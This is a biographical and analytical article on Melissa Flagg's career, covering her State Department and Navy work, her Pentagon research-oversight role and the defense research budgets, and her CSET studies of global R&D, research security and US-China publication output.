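# Melissa Flagg's career: from pharmaceutical chemistry to Pentagon research leadership and CSET

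## From pharmaceutical chemistry to government work on foreign science, to 2013

Melissa Flagg is an American scientist and policy adviser who trained in pharmacy and pharmaceutical chemistry and went to work for the US government in 2001. She became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research on October 26, 2015, according to her official Department of Defense biography, *Melissa L. Flagg*. The holder of that post oversees the department's science programs and laboratories. Her career bears on current arguments about AI and defense because she spent most of 2001 to 2017 in offices that fund American military research or track other countries' research. She has since used that experience to question whether the US should compete with China in AI on China's terms.

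### How the Pentagon pays for research

The armed services hold most of the money for defense research and run most of the programs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central civilian staff, sets priorities and oversees the work. Flagg described this arrangement in an interview with the Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, published as Montgomery and Flagg's *The Defense Research Funding Environment*. She explained that when no service wants to pay for a program that would mostly benefit another, the central staff can run it until someone decides who should own it.

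In Flagg's experience, the services often took a longer view than the central staff, contrary to what one would expect. Political appointees and senior officers write the strategy and then rotate out, while the services lock in their budgets, so lasting commitments tend to be found at lower levels.

Congress also divides the money for science into three numbered categories, and officials may not freely spend money from one on the work of another. *Lemnios Testimony 2013*, by Zachary Lemnios, then the Pentagon's research chief, gives figures that show the size of each category during Flagg's first long period there.

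| Category | What it pays for | Fiscal 2011 ($ billion) | Fiscal 2012 ($ billion) | Fiscal 2013, requested ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Foundational questions with no specific application in mind | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 6.2, applied research | Early work on problems that matter to the military | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | Building and trying out components and prototypes | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

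These sums are a small part of what the Pentagon calls research and development. The White House requested $76.6 billion for it in fiscal 2012, including $12.3 billion for early-stage science and technology, according to the American Institute of Physics' *FY 2012 Request for Defense Science and Technology Programs*. Most of the rest goes to developing and testing particular weapons and equipment.

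The Pentagon keeps basic research money, known as 6.1, separate from applied work because people in a military department are always drawn to this year's crisis. Flagg accepts that reason but thinks the separation has become too strict. An official with 6.1 money may refuse to aim a project at a known military problem on the grounds that policy forbids it. Universities avoid the applied money that could pay for such work because it often carries restrictions that basic research money does not. Flagg thinks the main benefit the Pentagon gets from basic research is that it comes to know scientists. In the conversation she published with Montgomery, her example is the improvised bombs that killed American troops after 2001. She says the department could respond quickly because its laboratories already had research it could use and it knew which academics to call.

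### Chemistry, and a way out of it

Flagg has a bachelor's degree in pharmacy and a doctorate in pharmaceutical chemistry. Biographies such as Perry World House's *Melissa Flagg* and AIAA's *Melissa L. Flagg* list both degrees without naming a university, but she says she spent her doctoral years in Arizona.

Flagg probably co-wrote *Pentacyclic triterpenes from Chuquiraga ulicina*, a 1999 paper in *Phytochemistry* by M. L. Flagg and colleagues. It describes ten compounds isolated from a South American shrub of the daisy family, six of them already known. All ten are triterpenes, a class of compounds common in plant waxes and resins. The initials, date and subject fit, but the catalogue entry gives neither a first name nor an institution.

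At that point, Flagg wanted to do pharmaceutical research in Panama. She told the story during a November 2025 visit to the College of William and Mary, and the student newspaper, The Flat Hat, reported it in *GRI visiting fellow, former Defense Official Flagg, discusses national security career*. Her attempt to set up the work in Panama went badly, though the article doesn't say why. She returned to Arizona, finished her doctorate and decided to quit science: "I'm going to be a bartender in St. Thomas." A pharmacist friend there was going to help her find a job, and she attended a week of bartending school. Then one of her undergraduate professors offered her a year of postdoctoral work. The same professor later persuaded her to apply for a policy fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society.

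The fellowship places people with science doctorates in government offices. It is a common route out of laboratory work and is open to people with a background in drug research. Davis, Djemil and Mughal (2019), in *Career Corner*, published interviews with one past fellow and two new ones. One of the new fellows had a doctorate in molecular pharmacology and was going to the National Institutes of Health. The other was going to the State Department, as Flagg had eighteen years earlier.

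### The State Department after September 11

Flagg moved to Washington in 2001 expecting to work on sustainable development in Africa and Latin America. The September 11 attacks, which came in her first week at the State Department, ended that plan.

Her work now concerned who could enter the country. American law already let consular officers refuse a visa to anyone they suspected of coming to take controlled technology out of the country. Since 1998, under a procedure called Visas Mantis, they had also sent applications in sensitive fields to Washington for other agencies to check. Consulates used the procedure far more often after the attacks. In the talk The Flat Hat reported, Flagg recalled that people in the military and the intelligence agencies wanted to ban foreign scientists from entering. Prominent researchers from countries such as Brazil and Russia were failing to get visas "for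 the first time in decades", which caused real political trouble.

The State Department had to send someone to meet with the agencies pressing for the restrictions. Flagg's supervisor disliked working with the military, so Flagg went. She attended the meetings for two years, and by the end she was the one at State who knew how the armed forces and the intelligence agencies worked. She told this story while looking back over 24 years, and she named none of the scientists. Her account is decent evidence of how she got into those meetings, but she gave no figure for how many researchers the consulates turned away.

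The experience was useful to her later because one agency could value a foreign scientist as a collaborator while another saw the same person as a source of leaks. She had spent two years hearing the second view from people who held it.

### The Navy's offices abroad

Flagg says she then moved to the Navy, much to her surprise. Her official biography doesn't date the move. It gives a single period, 2001 to 2009, for her work at the State Department and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's research funding agency, and describes the work in both as "global technology awareness, technical intelligence, and international S&T cooperation". Her two years of visa meetings suggest that she moved in about 2003.

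The Navy had long done the kind of work Flagg was about to do. She traces this tradition to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American wartime research, argued for federal funding of university science. Flagg points out that Bush also asked, in a short passage, for American scientists to be stationed overseas to keep up with the state of the art (Montgomery and Flagg). The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, soon took over the wartime research agency's liaison office in London.

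According to a chronology from ONR Global, the agency's international arm, the London staff surveyed and reported on European science from 1946. Offices followed in Tokyo in 1974 and Santiago in 2002. In 2003 the Navy formed ONR Global by merging these field offices with a unit that supplied technology to the fleet.

By September 2007, Flagg was director of ONR Global's International Liaison Office, according to the program of the *2007 Disruptive Technologies Conference* (2007), a two-day meeting of defense officials and contractors in Washington. She chaired a one-hour panel on "ultra hard problems", straight after a speech by James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Her four speakers covered subjects outside chemistry, including stray nuclear material, the prediction of human behavior, the continuous tracking of targets, and the identification of people from a distance. The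 program also included intelligence officials, special operations staff and research managers, the kind of mixed group she had learned to deal with at State.

The day-to-day work is harder to reconstruct, but the agency's own papers give some idea of it. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Science & Technology Ambassadors Foster Global Partnerships Abroad* (2009) describes its associate directors and science advisors returning from postings abroad for a yearly conference in Arlington, Virginia, and presents piracy, smuggling and terrorism as problems on which allied navies could share research. To explain why the Navy thought it needed such people, Meyers (2008) told potential recruits in *Science Advisor Recruiting Brief* that world spending on science and technology had doubled from about $0.5 trillion in 1996 to $1 trillion in 2006, and that this had greatly diluted the American share.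 Flagg made much the same point with newer numbers for the rest of her career.

### The Office of Technical Intelligence

In 2009 she moved to the Pentagon's central research staff as director of technical intelligence. In her jobs, technical intelligence meant following science and technology around the world to see what might matter for defense. It covers open research papers and commercial products as well as secrets.

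The work was under way by early 2010, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) described a Technical Intelligence effort meant to give the department a detailed understanding of how important fields were advancing. The office's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) is much more detailed. It covers the middle of Flagg's time as director, but it does not name her and leaves out classified work.

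The program had $3.3 million for fiscal 2012, or about one dollar in every 3,700 that the Pentagon spent on the three science categories. Part of the program's money paid for JASON, a group of about 65 scientists, most of them tenured professors with high security clearances, who write technical studies for the government. Their subjects in 2011 included electronic warfare, hypersonics and loose nuclear weapons, and they reviewed the department's priorities in basic research.

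The rest went on finding out what was happening elsewhere. Staff gave the intelligence agencies a formal list of what the department needed to know about foreign technology, then checked what existing intelligence products already covered. They pooled lists of emerging technologies with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, picked topics of common interest for case studies, and began comparing the tools each country used. They paid for workshops abroad through the National Academy of Sciences, starting with one on large data sets and computer processing. For fiscal 2012 they planned a war game on the harm an opponent could do with technology anyone can buy.

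The budget paper also describes an attempt to build a "horizon scanning" system with the intelligence agencies to notice new technologies early. A separate project, with $2.9 million for fiscal 2012, would set up data and trials to measure the accuracy of different forecasting techniques, including computer methods that group related work and look for weak signs of something new. Testing the methods while building the system seems sensible, since it can take ten or twenty years to find out that a technology forecast was wrong. The project's funding fell to about $0.5 million the following year, and the plan showed none from fiscal 2015 on.

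*Military Trolls for Disruptive Technologies* describes the scanning in more detail. The article dates from the time of Flagg's successor, Brian Beachkofski, and was published by AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics specialists. It covers two programs. In one, Technology Watch, an analyst enters the name of a known technology, and the software gathers data from separate sources and shows it on one screen. One algorithm, from the New Jersey company 1790 Analytics, searches patents. Another, from a Navy laboratory in Virginia, analyzes bibliometric data, such as counts of terms and citations in published papers. A steady rise in patents or citations suggests that a field is taking off. People then decide whether a technology the software has flagged could change how the military operates, and they can call the inventors or authors to ask where the work is going.

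Horizon Scanning, the second program, looks for things nobody has named yet, so analysts have no term to search for. Beachkofski's staff hoped to find the early conditions that come before a technology takes off and have software look for those instead. When they asked outside experts what was available, they learned that the science was less mature than they had expected. The prototype also could process only English text, although, according to ExecutiveGov, the system was supposed to help the Pentagon follow innovation in China. A reader who commented on the AFCEA article asked whether anyone had run the algorithm on papers and patents from before 2006 to see if it would have identified the smartphone. The testing project under Flagg was meant to answer a similar question.

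The general effort was Flagg's. The 2012 budget paper describes it while she was director, and another Department of Defense budget paper lists "Technology Horizon Scanning" among the inputs to laboratory planning in fiscal 2011. It is less clear whether the two named programs began under her. The AFCEA article puts their start two years before it appeared, but the article is undated. It must be from 2013 or later, because Beachkofski took over after Flagg left that year, so the programs quite possibly started in her time. The working prototype came out under Beachkofski. It seems fair to credit her with the groundwork and him with the system, which other agencies then took up. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Big Data to Forecast Threats Before They Happen* (2016) reported that by May 2016 a group drawn from across the national security agencies was holding its third meeting on the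 subject.

Flagg also did advisory work in these fields. Her Department of Defense biography lists the Commerce Department's Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, the National Academy of Sciences' Air Force Studies Board, and a term as executive secretary of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside science advisers. It gives no dates, so some of this service may fall after 2013. The Commerce committee is the closest to her early work at State. It advises on export controls, including the rule that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. This rule raises the same issue as the visa argument, but for scientists already in the country.

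## Overseeing defense research at the Pentagon, and the jobs before and after, 2013 to 2019

In 2013 Flagg left the Office of Technical Intelligence to become a senior program officer at the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private philanthropy in Chicago. She worked on its fellowships, focusing on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Recipients can spend the fellowship money however they like. The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows* lists three selection criteria: exceptional creativity, a record that promises important advances, and the potential for the award to help the person do more creative work. From 2014 to 2015 Flagg was also chief technology officer of PocketTea, a small start-up.

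She stayed at the foundation for about two and a half years. On May 3, 2017, she told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that she had given scientists money, asked for no reports and walked away, which she could do because it wasn't taxpayers' money. The hearing transcript, *Department of Defense Laboratories and Their Contributions to Military Operations and Readiness* (2019), is the best source on her next job, because she spoke less than four months after leaving it and, as she pointed out, no longer had to worry about the department's lawyers.

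### The research post and its budget

Flagg expected to stay in philanthropy, but the Obama administration asked her to come back as a political appointee. She became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research in October 2015. The following March, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter announced her appointment to the Senior Executive Service, the senior ranks of the federal civil service (Edwards, 2016, *John McNellis, Melissa Flagg Appointed to DoD Leadership Roles*).

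She served until the administration ended in January 2017, almost certainly for about 15 months. The dates add up to just under 15 months, and she gave the senators the same figure in 2017. In her 2025 talk at William and Mary, she remembered it as 18 months (The Flat Hat).

Flagg was one of several deputies to Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary for research and engineering. Others handled systems engineering, rapid fielding of equipment and developmental testing, according to a 2013 Department of Defense staff list, *Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (ASD(R&E)) Leadership*. Flagg oversaw the laboratories and the science programs, from basic research through advanced technology development. Welby told Congress in 2016 that the department employed more than 39,000 scientists and engineers at 63 laboratories and engineering centers in 22 states.

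In December 2015, Congress settled her first budget, approving $13.25 billion for science and technology in fiscal 2016, about $1 billion more than the White House had requested (Henry, 2015, *FY 2016 Appropriations*).

| Category | Fiscal 2015 ($ billion) | Fiscal 2016, requested ($ billion) | Fiscal 2016, approved ($ billion) | Change from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | 2.28 | 2.09 | 2.31 | +1.4% |
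| 6.2, applied research | 4.65 | 4.71 | 5.00 | +7.7% |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | 5.33 | 5.46 | 5.94 | +11.5% |

Flagg did not control most of this money. The request included about $2.2 billion each for the Army, Navy and Air Force, and $3.0 billion for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk projects, according to the American Institute of Physics' *FY 2016 Budget Request*. That left about $2.7 billion for all other defense agencies and central programs.

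*Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs* (2016), the transcript of a February 2016 House Armed Services Committee hearing, shows the same division. Welby spoke for the department as a whole, and the research chiefs of the three services and DARPA then spoke for their own programs; Flagg did not testify.

### What the office could and couldn't do

In *DoD Research and Engineering Enterprise*, her slides for an April 2016 conference, Flagg described the central staff's role in basic research as providing leadership, oversight and coherence. She also listed several programs the department used to attract scientists. One faculty fellowship paid up to $3 million over five years for risky basic research. A companion program gave researchers in military laboratories $600,000 over three years to work with one of those fellows. The Minerva Research Initiative paid for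 social science on regions of strategic interest.

Flagg also presented a plan for a Defense Enterprise Science Initiative, which would fund basic research only where a company or a military laboratory was doing its own research alongside it. This would involve a potential user of the results from the start. She later argued for this kind of arrangement in general.

She had much less control over how the laboratories hired people. Congress passed a law, signed in December 2014, that let laboratory directors hire students without the usual federal process. More than two years later, the laboratories still couldn't do it. Jeffery Holland, who had run the Army's engineering research center, told the senators that the Pentagon had never passed the authority down. The former research director of the Naval Research Laboratory said his summer student program had fallen from about 500 people a year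 to a low of 45, and had recovered to only about half its old size.

Flagg blamed the lawyers and personnel offices. She told the Senate Armed Services Committee that every lawyer between a senator and a laboratory director could say no, and that personnel officials cared more about treating everyone the same than about the mission. She described her own term as "banging my head against a wall" and admitted that she had contributed to the problem. Senator Jeanne Shaheen answered that lawyers could do this only because the department's leaders let them, and Flagg agreed.

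Holland, who had worked on the receiving end of these decisions, described much the same thing. His account is useful support because a former official has an obvious reason to blame the lawyers. He said that each service added its own legal and personnel interpretation to whatever the central staff issued, and that the whole process took two to four years. A deputy assistant secretary who would leave in 15 months had little chance of completing such a change.

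### Robots, laboratories and the Third Offset

Under Carter, the Pentagon was promoting the Third Offset Strategy. Flagg explained it at a ground robotics conference in March 2016, in slides titled *DoD Research and Engineering* (2016). An offset makes up for a disadvantage by shifting competition to areas that favor you. In the 1950s, the US relied on nuclear weapons instead of paying for an army to match the Soviet bloc's. After Vietnam, it used stealth, precision weapons and better surveillance to make up for smaller numbers.

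The third offset was mostly about autonomy. Machines would make decisions that humans are too slow to make, as in missile and cyber defense, and people would work with software on decisions that need judgment. It also covered swarms of unmanned vehicles and weapons that could cooperate when communications failed. Flagg's list of unsolved problems included how to judge the safety and performance of systems that learn and change their behavior over time. In April she put artificial intelligence first on a list of six fields that would shape the future, ahead of computing, materials and the biosciences.

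Official slides set out department policy, and her staff may well have written much of the text, so the slides are better evidence of what she was promoting in 2016 than of what she personally thought. But her later argument that the US should not copy China's approach to AI follows the logic of an offset.

The timing was bad because programs that start at the end of an administration often don't survive the next one. At the February hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Representative Joe Wilson, said he supported many of the Pentagon's proposals but worried they were "too little too late."

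Flagg spent much of her time visiting laboratories, and she told the senators that she probably did so more than anyone else on the central staff. Nobody can check that comparison, but some of her visits are on record. In October 2016 she toured the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego, which keeps career and medical data on more than 10 million service members. She called the records "phenomenal," according to CHIPS's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research Visits NHRC* (2016).

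Three weeks later she gave the keynote at an open house of the Army Research Laboratory outside Washington. The laboratory had begun Open Campus, a program that let outside researchers, including foreign nationals, work alongside Army scientists and use their equipment, but offered partners no money. McNally (2016) reported in *Army lab open house draws potential partners* that Flagg praised the Army for taking a risk when it would have been easier to turn away anyone without a badge. Fifteen years earlier she had sat in meetings where military officials wanted to keep foreign scientists out of the country.

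### What became of the post

The Pentagon eliminated Flagg's title soon after she left. In the defense law for fiscal 2017, Congress ordered the Pentagon to break up the large organization that handled research, purchasing and logistics. Thomas (2017) wrote that a main aim was a research culture more willing to take risks. On February 1, 2018, a Department of Defense memo moved her former colleagues to a new under secretary for research and engineering. According to C4ISRNET's *Revealed*, the structure approved that July had only directorates on the research side, with no assistant secretaries or deputy assistant secretaries. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that the directors who replaced the assistant secretaries would not need Senate confirmation.

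The old layer of management has since returned. By February 2024, an Assistant Secretary for Science and Technology oversaw the department's science programs and workforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Department of War's 2026 staff list, *R&E Leadership*, shows Joseph Jewell in that job and includes deputies for "S&T Foundations" and "S&T Futures." Judging by their titles, those two deputy jobs are the closest to Flagg's old post.

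### Her case against the walls

In the conversation published by the Stimson Center, Flagg drew on these years to explain what she thinks is wrong with the system (Montgomery and Flagg). She objects to protecting basic research mainly because it cuts scientists off from the people who might use their work. She thinks good research goes in loops, in which engineers try something that fails, a theorist explains why, an experimentalist tests a new version, and the engineers try again. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, is famous for putting all these people together, although she suspects nostalgia has improved its reputation. When each stage has its own budget, the people who should be talking to each other compete for money instead.

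Her other example is the moon landing. She points out that it was an engineering project with a very specific goal, though people often cite it as a triumph of basic science. She credits the good basic science that came out of it to the same kind of feedback loops and to enormous funding.

Flagg wants the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university science, to stick to basic research and resist pressure to solve practical problems. But she objects to the Pentagon running its own basic research in the same way.

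The case for the wall is still strong. The former Naval Research Laboratory director told the senators that his laboratory's work had led to radar, sonar and satellite navigation, and that results from basic science can take decades to matter. A manager who has to answer for this year's military problems would struggle to defend work like that. Even Flagg's favorite example, the response to roadside bombs, also supports the wall, because the department could draw on existing research only if somebody had paid for it before there was a use for it.

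One of her interviewers, Michael Desch, said that when the government began funding university science after the Second World War, scientists feared that Congress would spend the money on its own political interests. Flagg replied that Vannevar Bush, whom people usually quote in defense of pure science, also expected the government to solve practical problems. That is a fair reading of Bush, but it doesn't really answer the worry about politics.

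She also says that protecting basic research has stripped the Pentagon of more flexible money for applied work. The budget for her own first year doesn't fit this claim well, since basic research grew by 1.4 percent while the two applied categories grew by 7.7 and 11.5 percent. One year can't settle the matter, and much of her complaint is about rules. Still, she is more convincing on how the department uses its basic research than on the idea that basic research has left too little money for everything else.

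In 2017 Flagg argued for more long-term work. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether bigger research budgets would help the US stay ahead of China, Flagg said the country had to keep investing to stay competitive. But she also said that while everyone else runs the marathon, "somebody needs to invent the train," and that some researchers should go back to first principles and look for a different way to win.

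### Decentralized money and short-lived strategies

Flagg is suspicious of coordination. She argues that a central plan works well in peacetime but goes wrong in a war because the enemy adapts. A rival can also use a published list of priorities to learn what the US will depend on and therefore what to attack. Having many offices back different ideas wastes some money, but it leaves more options when the original plan fails. Desch made a similar point, that nobody can know in advance which research will matter.

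David Montgomery, the other interviewer, asked whether some department-wide problems might go unsolved if the services hold the money and follow their own priorities. Flagg answered that the central staff should fill the gaps. That works for a neglected research topic, but not for the hiring dispute. Holland said the laboratories' original personnel reforms had succeeded because they had a clear champion, and he wanted the new under secretary to be the next one. Flagg wanted Congress to press the under secretary to confront the lawyers too. So she would let many people choose the research, but she wants someone at the top who can overrule those blocking it.

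Her observation that service budgets outlast central strategy fits with this, though she doesn't think it should work this way. Scientists can't build anything on funding that starts and stops every year, and the department loses touch with them when it funds them this way. Her own job is an example of how short-lived central roles can be. She held it for 15 months, and the Pentagon abolished the title about a year and a half later. But when money is locked in, a service can keep paying for a project long after the reason for it has gone.

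She would also change how the department judges its program managers. They currently report how fast they spend and how many papers and prizes their grants produce. She would ask them every year, or every three years, what they have learned.

### The Army's office near Boston

After leaving the Pentagon in 2017, Flagg founded a consulting firm, Flagg Consulting LLC. She was also an adjunct senior fellow in the technology program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. On January 12, 2018, the center announced that she was returning to government to lead the Army Research Laboratory's northeast office (CNAS (2018)).

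The office officially opened in April 2018 on Northeastern University's campus in Burlington, Massachusetts, near Boston. It was the last of four regional sites, following those at the University of Southern California, the University of Texas and the University of Chicago, according to Northeastern's *Northeastern, Army Research Lab partner to develop technologies to keep warfighters safe*. All four extended the Open Campus program that she had praised in 2016. The laboratory's director, Philip Perconti, said people who worked near each other would come to trust each other (U.S. Army). The planned partners included MIT, Harvard, the University of Massachusetts, start-ups and large defense companies such as Raytheon.

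Flagg's job was to shorten the path from a discovery to something the Army could buy. Normally a scientist hands finished work to an engineer, who hands it to a manufacturer, and the Army learns late that nobody can make the product cheaply. She wanted academics, Army scientists, manufacturers and the officials who decide what soldiers need to work together from the beginning, as "a 'soup,' rather than a relay race," she told Government Executive (*Army Eyes Faster Weapons Development with a New Collaboration Hub*, 2018). She was trying out in one region the same idea she later described to the Stimson Center as feedback loops.

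The office focused on the Boston area's strengths, especially materials and manufacturing. Flagg hoped for materials that would make the Army's next helicopters last longer and its next combat vehicles lighter and stronger. The office also planned to work on cyber defense and on using AI to improve soldiers' targeting. The regional sites had no direct tie to the Army's six official modernization priorities, but Major General Cedric Wins, who commanded the laboratory's parent organization, said the sites' discoveries could contribute to those priorities, depending on how quickly they matured.

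## Studying global research, China and AI at CSET, from 2019

By late 2019 Flagg had left the Army and was a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center Georgetown University had opened that year. She had the title by November 12, when she lectured in Texas on whether America could compete on its own strengths and values, according to the Clements Center's *Science and Strategy* (2019).

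CSET studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. In 2020 its founding director, Jason Matheny, testified to Congress about AI and jobs, while his staff wrote about Chinese scholarships, immigration and computer chips, according to CSET's roundup of press coverage. The center had large collections of research papers, job advertisements and investment records, and data scientists to work on them. Flagg's office at the Pentagon had tried to track scientific research worldwide for officials. At CSET she could do much the same work with open data and publish the results.

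### The other half of the world's research

Most of her later CSET work builds on the figures in a short brief from June 2020, *Global R&D and a New Era of Alliances*. World spending on research and development (R&D) roughly tripled, from about $0.7 trillion in 2000 to between $2.0 and $2.2 trillion in 2018. American spending only doubled in that time, so the US share of the total fell. The US had paid for 69 percent of the world's R&D in 1960, but by 2018 its share was just under 28 percent and China's was about 26 percent.

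Flagg pointed out that those last two numbers, which many people in Washington read as the score in a race, add up to only about half of the total. The US and six other countries (Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, France and the United Kingdom) accounted for more than half of the world's R&D spending, while Russia accounted for 2 percent. She concluded that the US should build research alliances with countries like those six, rather than let its rivals set the rules "or try to compete on their terms."

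The sum is correct, but an American-led alliance couldn't automatically draw on all of it. Companies pay for most research in countries such as Japan and Germany, and friendly relations between governments don't make those companies' budgets available to the alliance. India isn't a US treaty ally. The figures do show that no single country, including China, is close to having the majority the US once had. The figures are also adjusted for what money buys in each country, which makes Chinese spending look larger than it would at market exchange rates, so the adjustment doesn't favor her argument.

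### Redesigning the American system

Three months later, Flagg applied the same reasoning to the US with Paul Harris, a CSET adjunct fellow on the staff of the Australian National University. In *System Re-engineering*, Flagg and Harris (2020) wrote that American science policy still followed Vannevar Bush's 1945 plan, although the government no longer paid for most of the research. In 2018, the government funded 22 percent of American R&D and industry funded 70 percent. Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Apple together spent far more on R&D than the big defense contractors did.

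Flagg and Harris drew a grid. Its columns are six groups that shape research: the federal government, state and local governments, industry, philanthropy, universities and foreign partners. Its rows are four things they can contribute: money, people, infrastructure and rules. The grid is meant to keep officials from changing one part of the system without considering the rest. For example, industry is now the main employer of researchers, so its hiring influences what students choose to study. If the government puts money into a fashionable field that has too few trained people, employers may just hire scientists away from one another.

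They wanted the federal government to act as "connective tissue" between these groups. The White House science office would write a new framework with states, companies and foreign partners. Other agencies would list the laboratories and computing power the country needs, match state money for universities, and start joint programs with allies. Flagg and Harris also proposed a system for scanning research around the world in real time. It would be similar to the horizon scanning Flagg had begun at the Pentagon, but open to the public.

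They would keep university research open and let researchers move a project into a government laboratory when it became sensitive. That seems more practical than asking universities to do more applied work under tighter security. But the brief doesn't rank its proposals or estimate their costs.

A companion essay came out on September 9, 2020, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond the Endless Frontier*, and CSET reprinted it as *How to Lead Innovation in a Changed World*. It responded to the Endless Frontier Act, a bill that would have spent $100 billion on science and technology to "combat China." Flagg and Harris argued that more federal money was unlikely to change industry's dominant position. A simple calculation supports them, since $100 billion over the bill's five years would have raised the federal share of American R&D from 22 percent to about 25 percent, if nothing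 else changed.

The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2015. It paid for 44 percent, and none of the several kinds of funder that shared the rest gave as much. Flagg and Harris were therefore wrong to conclude from the 44 percent figure that the government was no longer the largest funder. In *Science Policy From the Ground Up*, published a year after their paper, Flagg and Garg (2021) wrote more carefully that the government paid for less than half of basic science and was less dominant than before.

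### Who protects the research

Flagg had spent two years after September 11 in meetings about keeping foreign scientists out. In September 2020 she returned to the problem and proposed a different approach. CSET's *Bolstering U.S. Research Security* summarizes the proposal, and Flagg and Arnold (2021) give the full argument in *A New Institutional Approach to Research Security in the United States*. They define research security as stopping foreign actors from getting research by theft, deception, coercion or other means that break the law or scientific norms.

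They accepted that China was doing this on a large scale but argued that the government's main tools reach only part of American science. Prosecutors charged Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, with hiding his role in a Chinese recruitment program from the federal agencies that funded him. Joining the program was not necessarily a crime. The government had a case because he had taken its money. It would have no such case against a scientist working on a company's own funds, and about three-quarters of American R&D has no federal funding.

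The government also knows less about research than it used to. Its own scientists do only about 10 percent of the country's R&D, and few FBI agents have worked in a laboratory. Many researchers also don't want to help the agents. In 2009, the FBI and the Federation of American Scientists surveyed 1,332 scientists, and 76 percent agreed that law enforcement did not understand their work.

Flagg and Arnold proposed a research security clearinghouse that the government would help start but not run. A scientist unsure about a foreign partner, a new employee or a trip could ask it for advice based on open sources, without starting an investigation. It would have offices in the main research regions and might eventually sell subscriptions to its assessments. They modeled it on the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, founded in 2002, where company analysts, federal investigators and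 academics share information about online crime.

The point about legal authority is the strongest part of the argument because it follows directly from who pays for research. The evidence on trust is thinner because the survey was more than ten years old, and Flagg and Arnold admitted they had little direct evidence that the government's shrinking role had made mistrust worse. The cybercrime model also has a problem, because a company that criminals have robbed usually wants the police to catch them, but a researcher with an undeclared foreign contract may be the person the police are looking for. The cyber alliance has referred thousands of cases to law enforcement. A clearinghouse that did the same could quickly lose scientists' trust, but if it never referred cases, it might not satisfy the FBI.

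Flagg and Arnold doubted that a roundtable Congress had set up at the National Academies would give scientists the specific help they needed. After four years, the roundtable's co-chairs concluded that much had been done but much more was needed, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). Others have since taken up parts of Flagg and Arnold's idea. CRSI (2026), a nongovernmental organization, offers universities, companies and governments risk assessments based on open sources. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal that, like Flagg and Arnold's, criticizes current policy for concentrating on university faculty and neglecting the private sector.

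### Counting clusters of papers

Spending figures measure only what countries put into research. To compare research output, Toney and Flagg (2021) used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers by their citations, in *Comparing the United States' and China's Leading Roles*. The map draws on six databases, including a large Chinese one (Price, 2021, *New Interactive Resource CSET Map of Science*).

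Software sorted nearly 105 million papers into 126,915 clusters whose papers cite each other more than they cite papers elsewhere. Each cluster is something like a narrow research topic, with about 830 papers on average. Toney and Flagg then assigned each paper to the countries where its authors' institutions are, so a paper by one scientist in Boston and another in Beijing counts for both countries. The country with the most papers in a cluster counts as leading it, even if its share is well below half.

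Clusters that cite each other heavily sit close together on the map. Toney and Flagg merged neighboring clusters into 25 large regions of science, divided each region into ten districts, and counted the leaders again at each level.

| Level | Total | US leads | China leads | Another country leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 126,915 | 46,837 | 36,125 | 42,526 |
| Districts | 250 | 122 | 127 | 1 (India) |
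| Regions | 25 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

The remaining 1,427 clusters have no clear leader. The US is ahead when the papers are grouped into narrow topics, but grouping the same papers into broad fields puts China ahead. The rest of the world leads a third of the clusters but almost none of the broad fields.

Suppose, for example, that a region has three clusters of 100 papers each. Germany, Japan and South Korea each lead a different cluster with 40 papers, and the US has 30 papers in every cluster. The US leads none of the clusters, but it leads the region with 90 papers because the other countries are each strong in only one cluster. A large country that does a fair amount of research on every topic will look stronger as the categories get bigger.

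This supports Flagg's case against the two-country picture better than the spending totals do, because it can show which ally is strong in which topic. It also shows how thin a lead can be. In the regions the US led, its share ranged from 17 to 32 percent, and China's ranged from 19 to 30 percent in the regions it led. (An endnote defines these percentages as shares of clusters, but this is hard to square with the US leading 37 percent of all clusters. They are more likely shares of papers.)

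The brief's summary blurred the result by stating that China and the US together "dominate almost two-thirds" of publication output, when that figure is the share of clusters they lead. Readers naturally took it as a share of papers. Science and Technology Daily's *CSET* (2021), a Chinese newspaper report, stated that the two countries produce almost two-thirds of the world's research publications, and the Financial Times made the same mistake.

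Counting papers also gives a weak paper as much weight as an important one, and many of the papers are old, which probably understates how strong China had become by 2021. The results depend on which papers are counted. In computer science, each country led in five of the ten districts, China in applied subjects such as language processing and speech recognition, and the US in more theoretical ones. But in a separate CSET study of only 13 top AI conferences, the US still had 51 percent of the papers in 2019, down from 55 percent in 2010, while China's share had risen from 13 to 31 percent.

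Toney and Flagg wrote another brief that November, *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, which covered the ten countries that published the most from 2010 to 2019. Papers with authors in more than one country received more citations, and the gap was largest for China. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* reported that the result still held with data through 2022. This result fits Flagg's case for working with other countries, but it doesn't prove that collaboration improves research, since the best scientists may also find foreign partners more easily.

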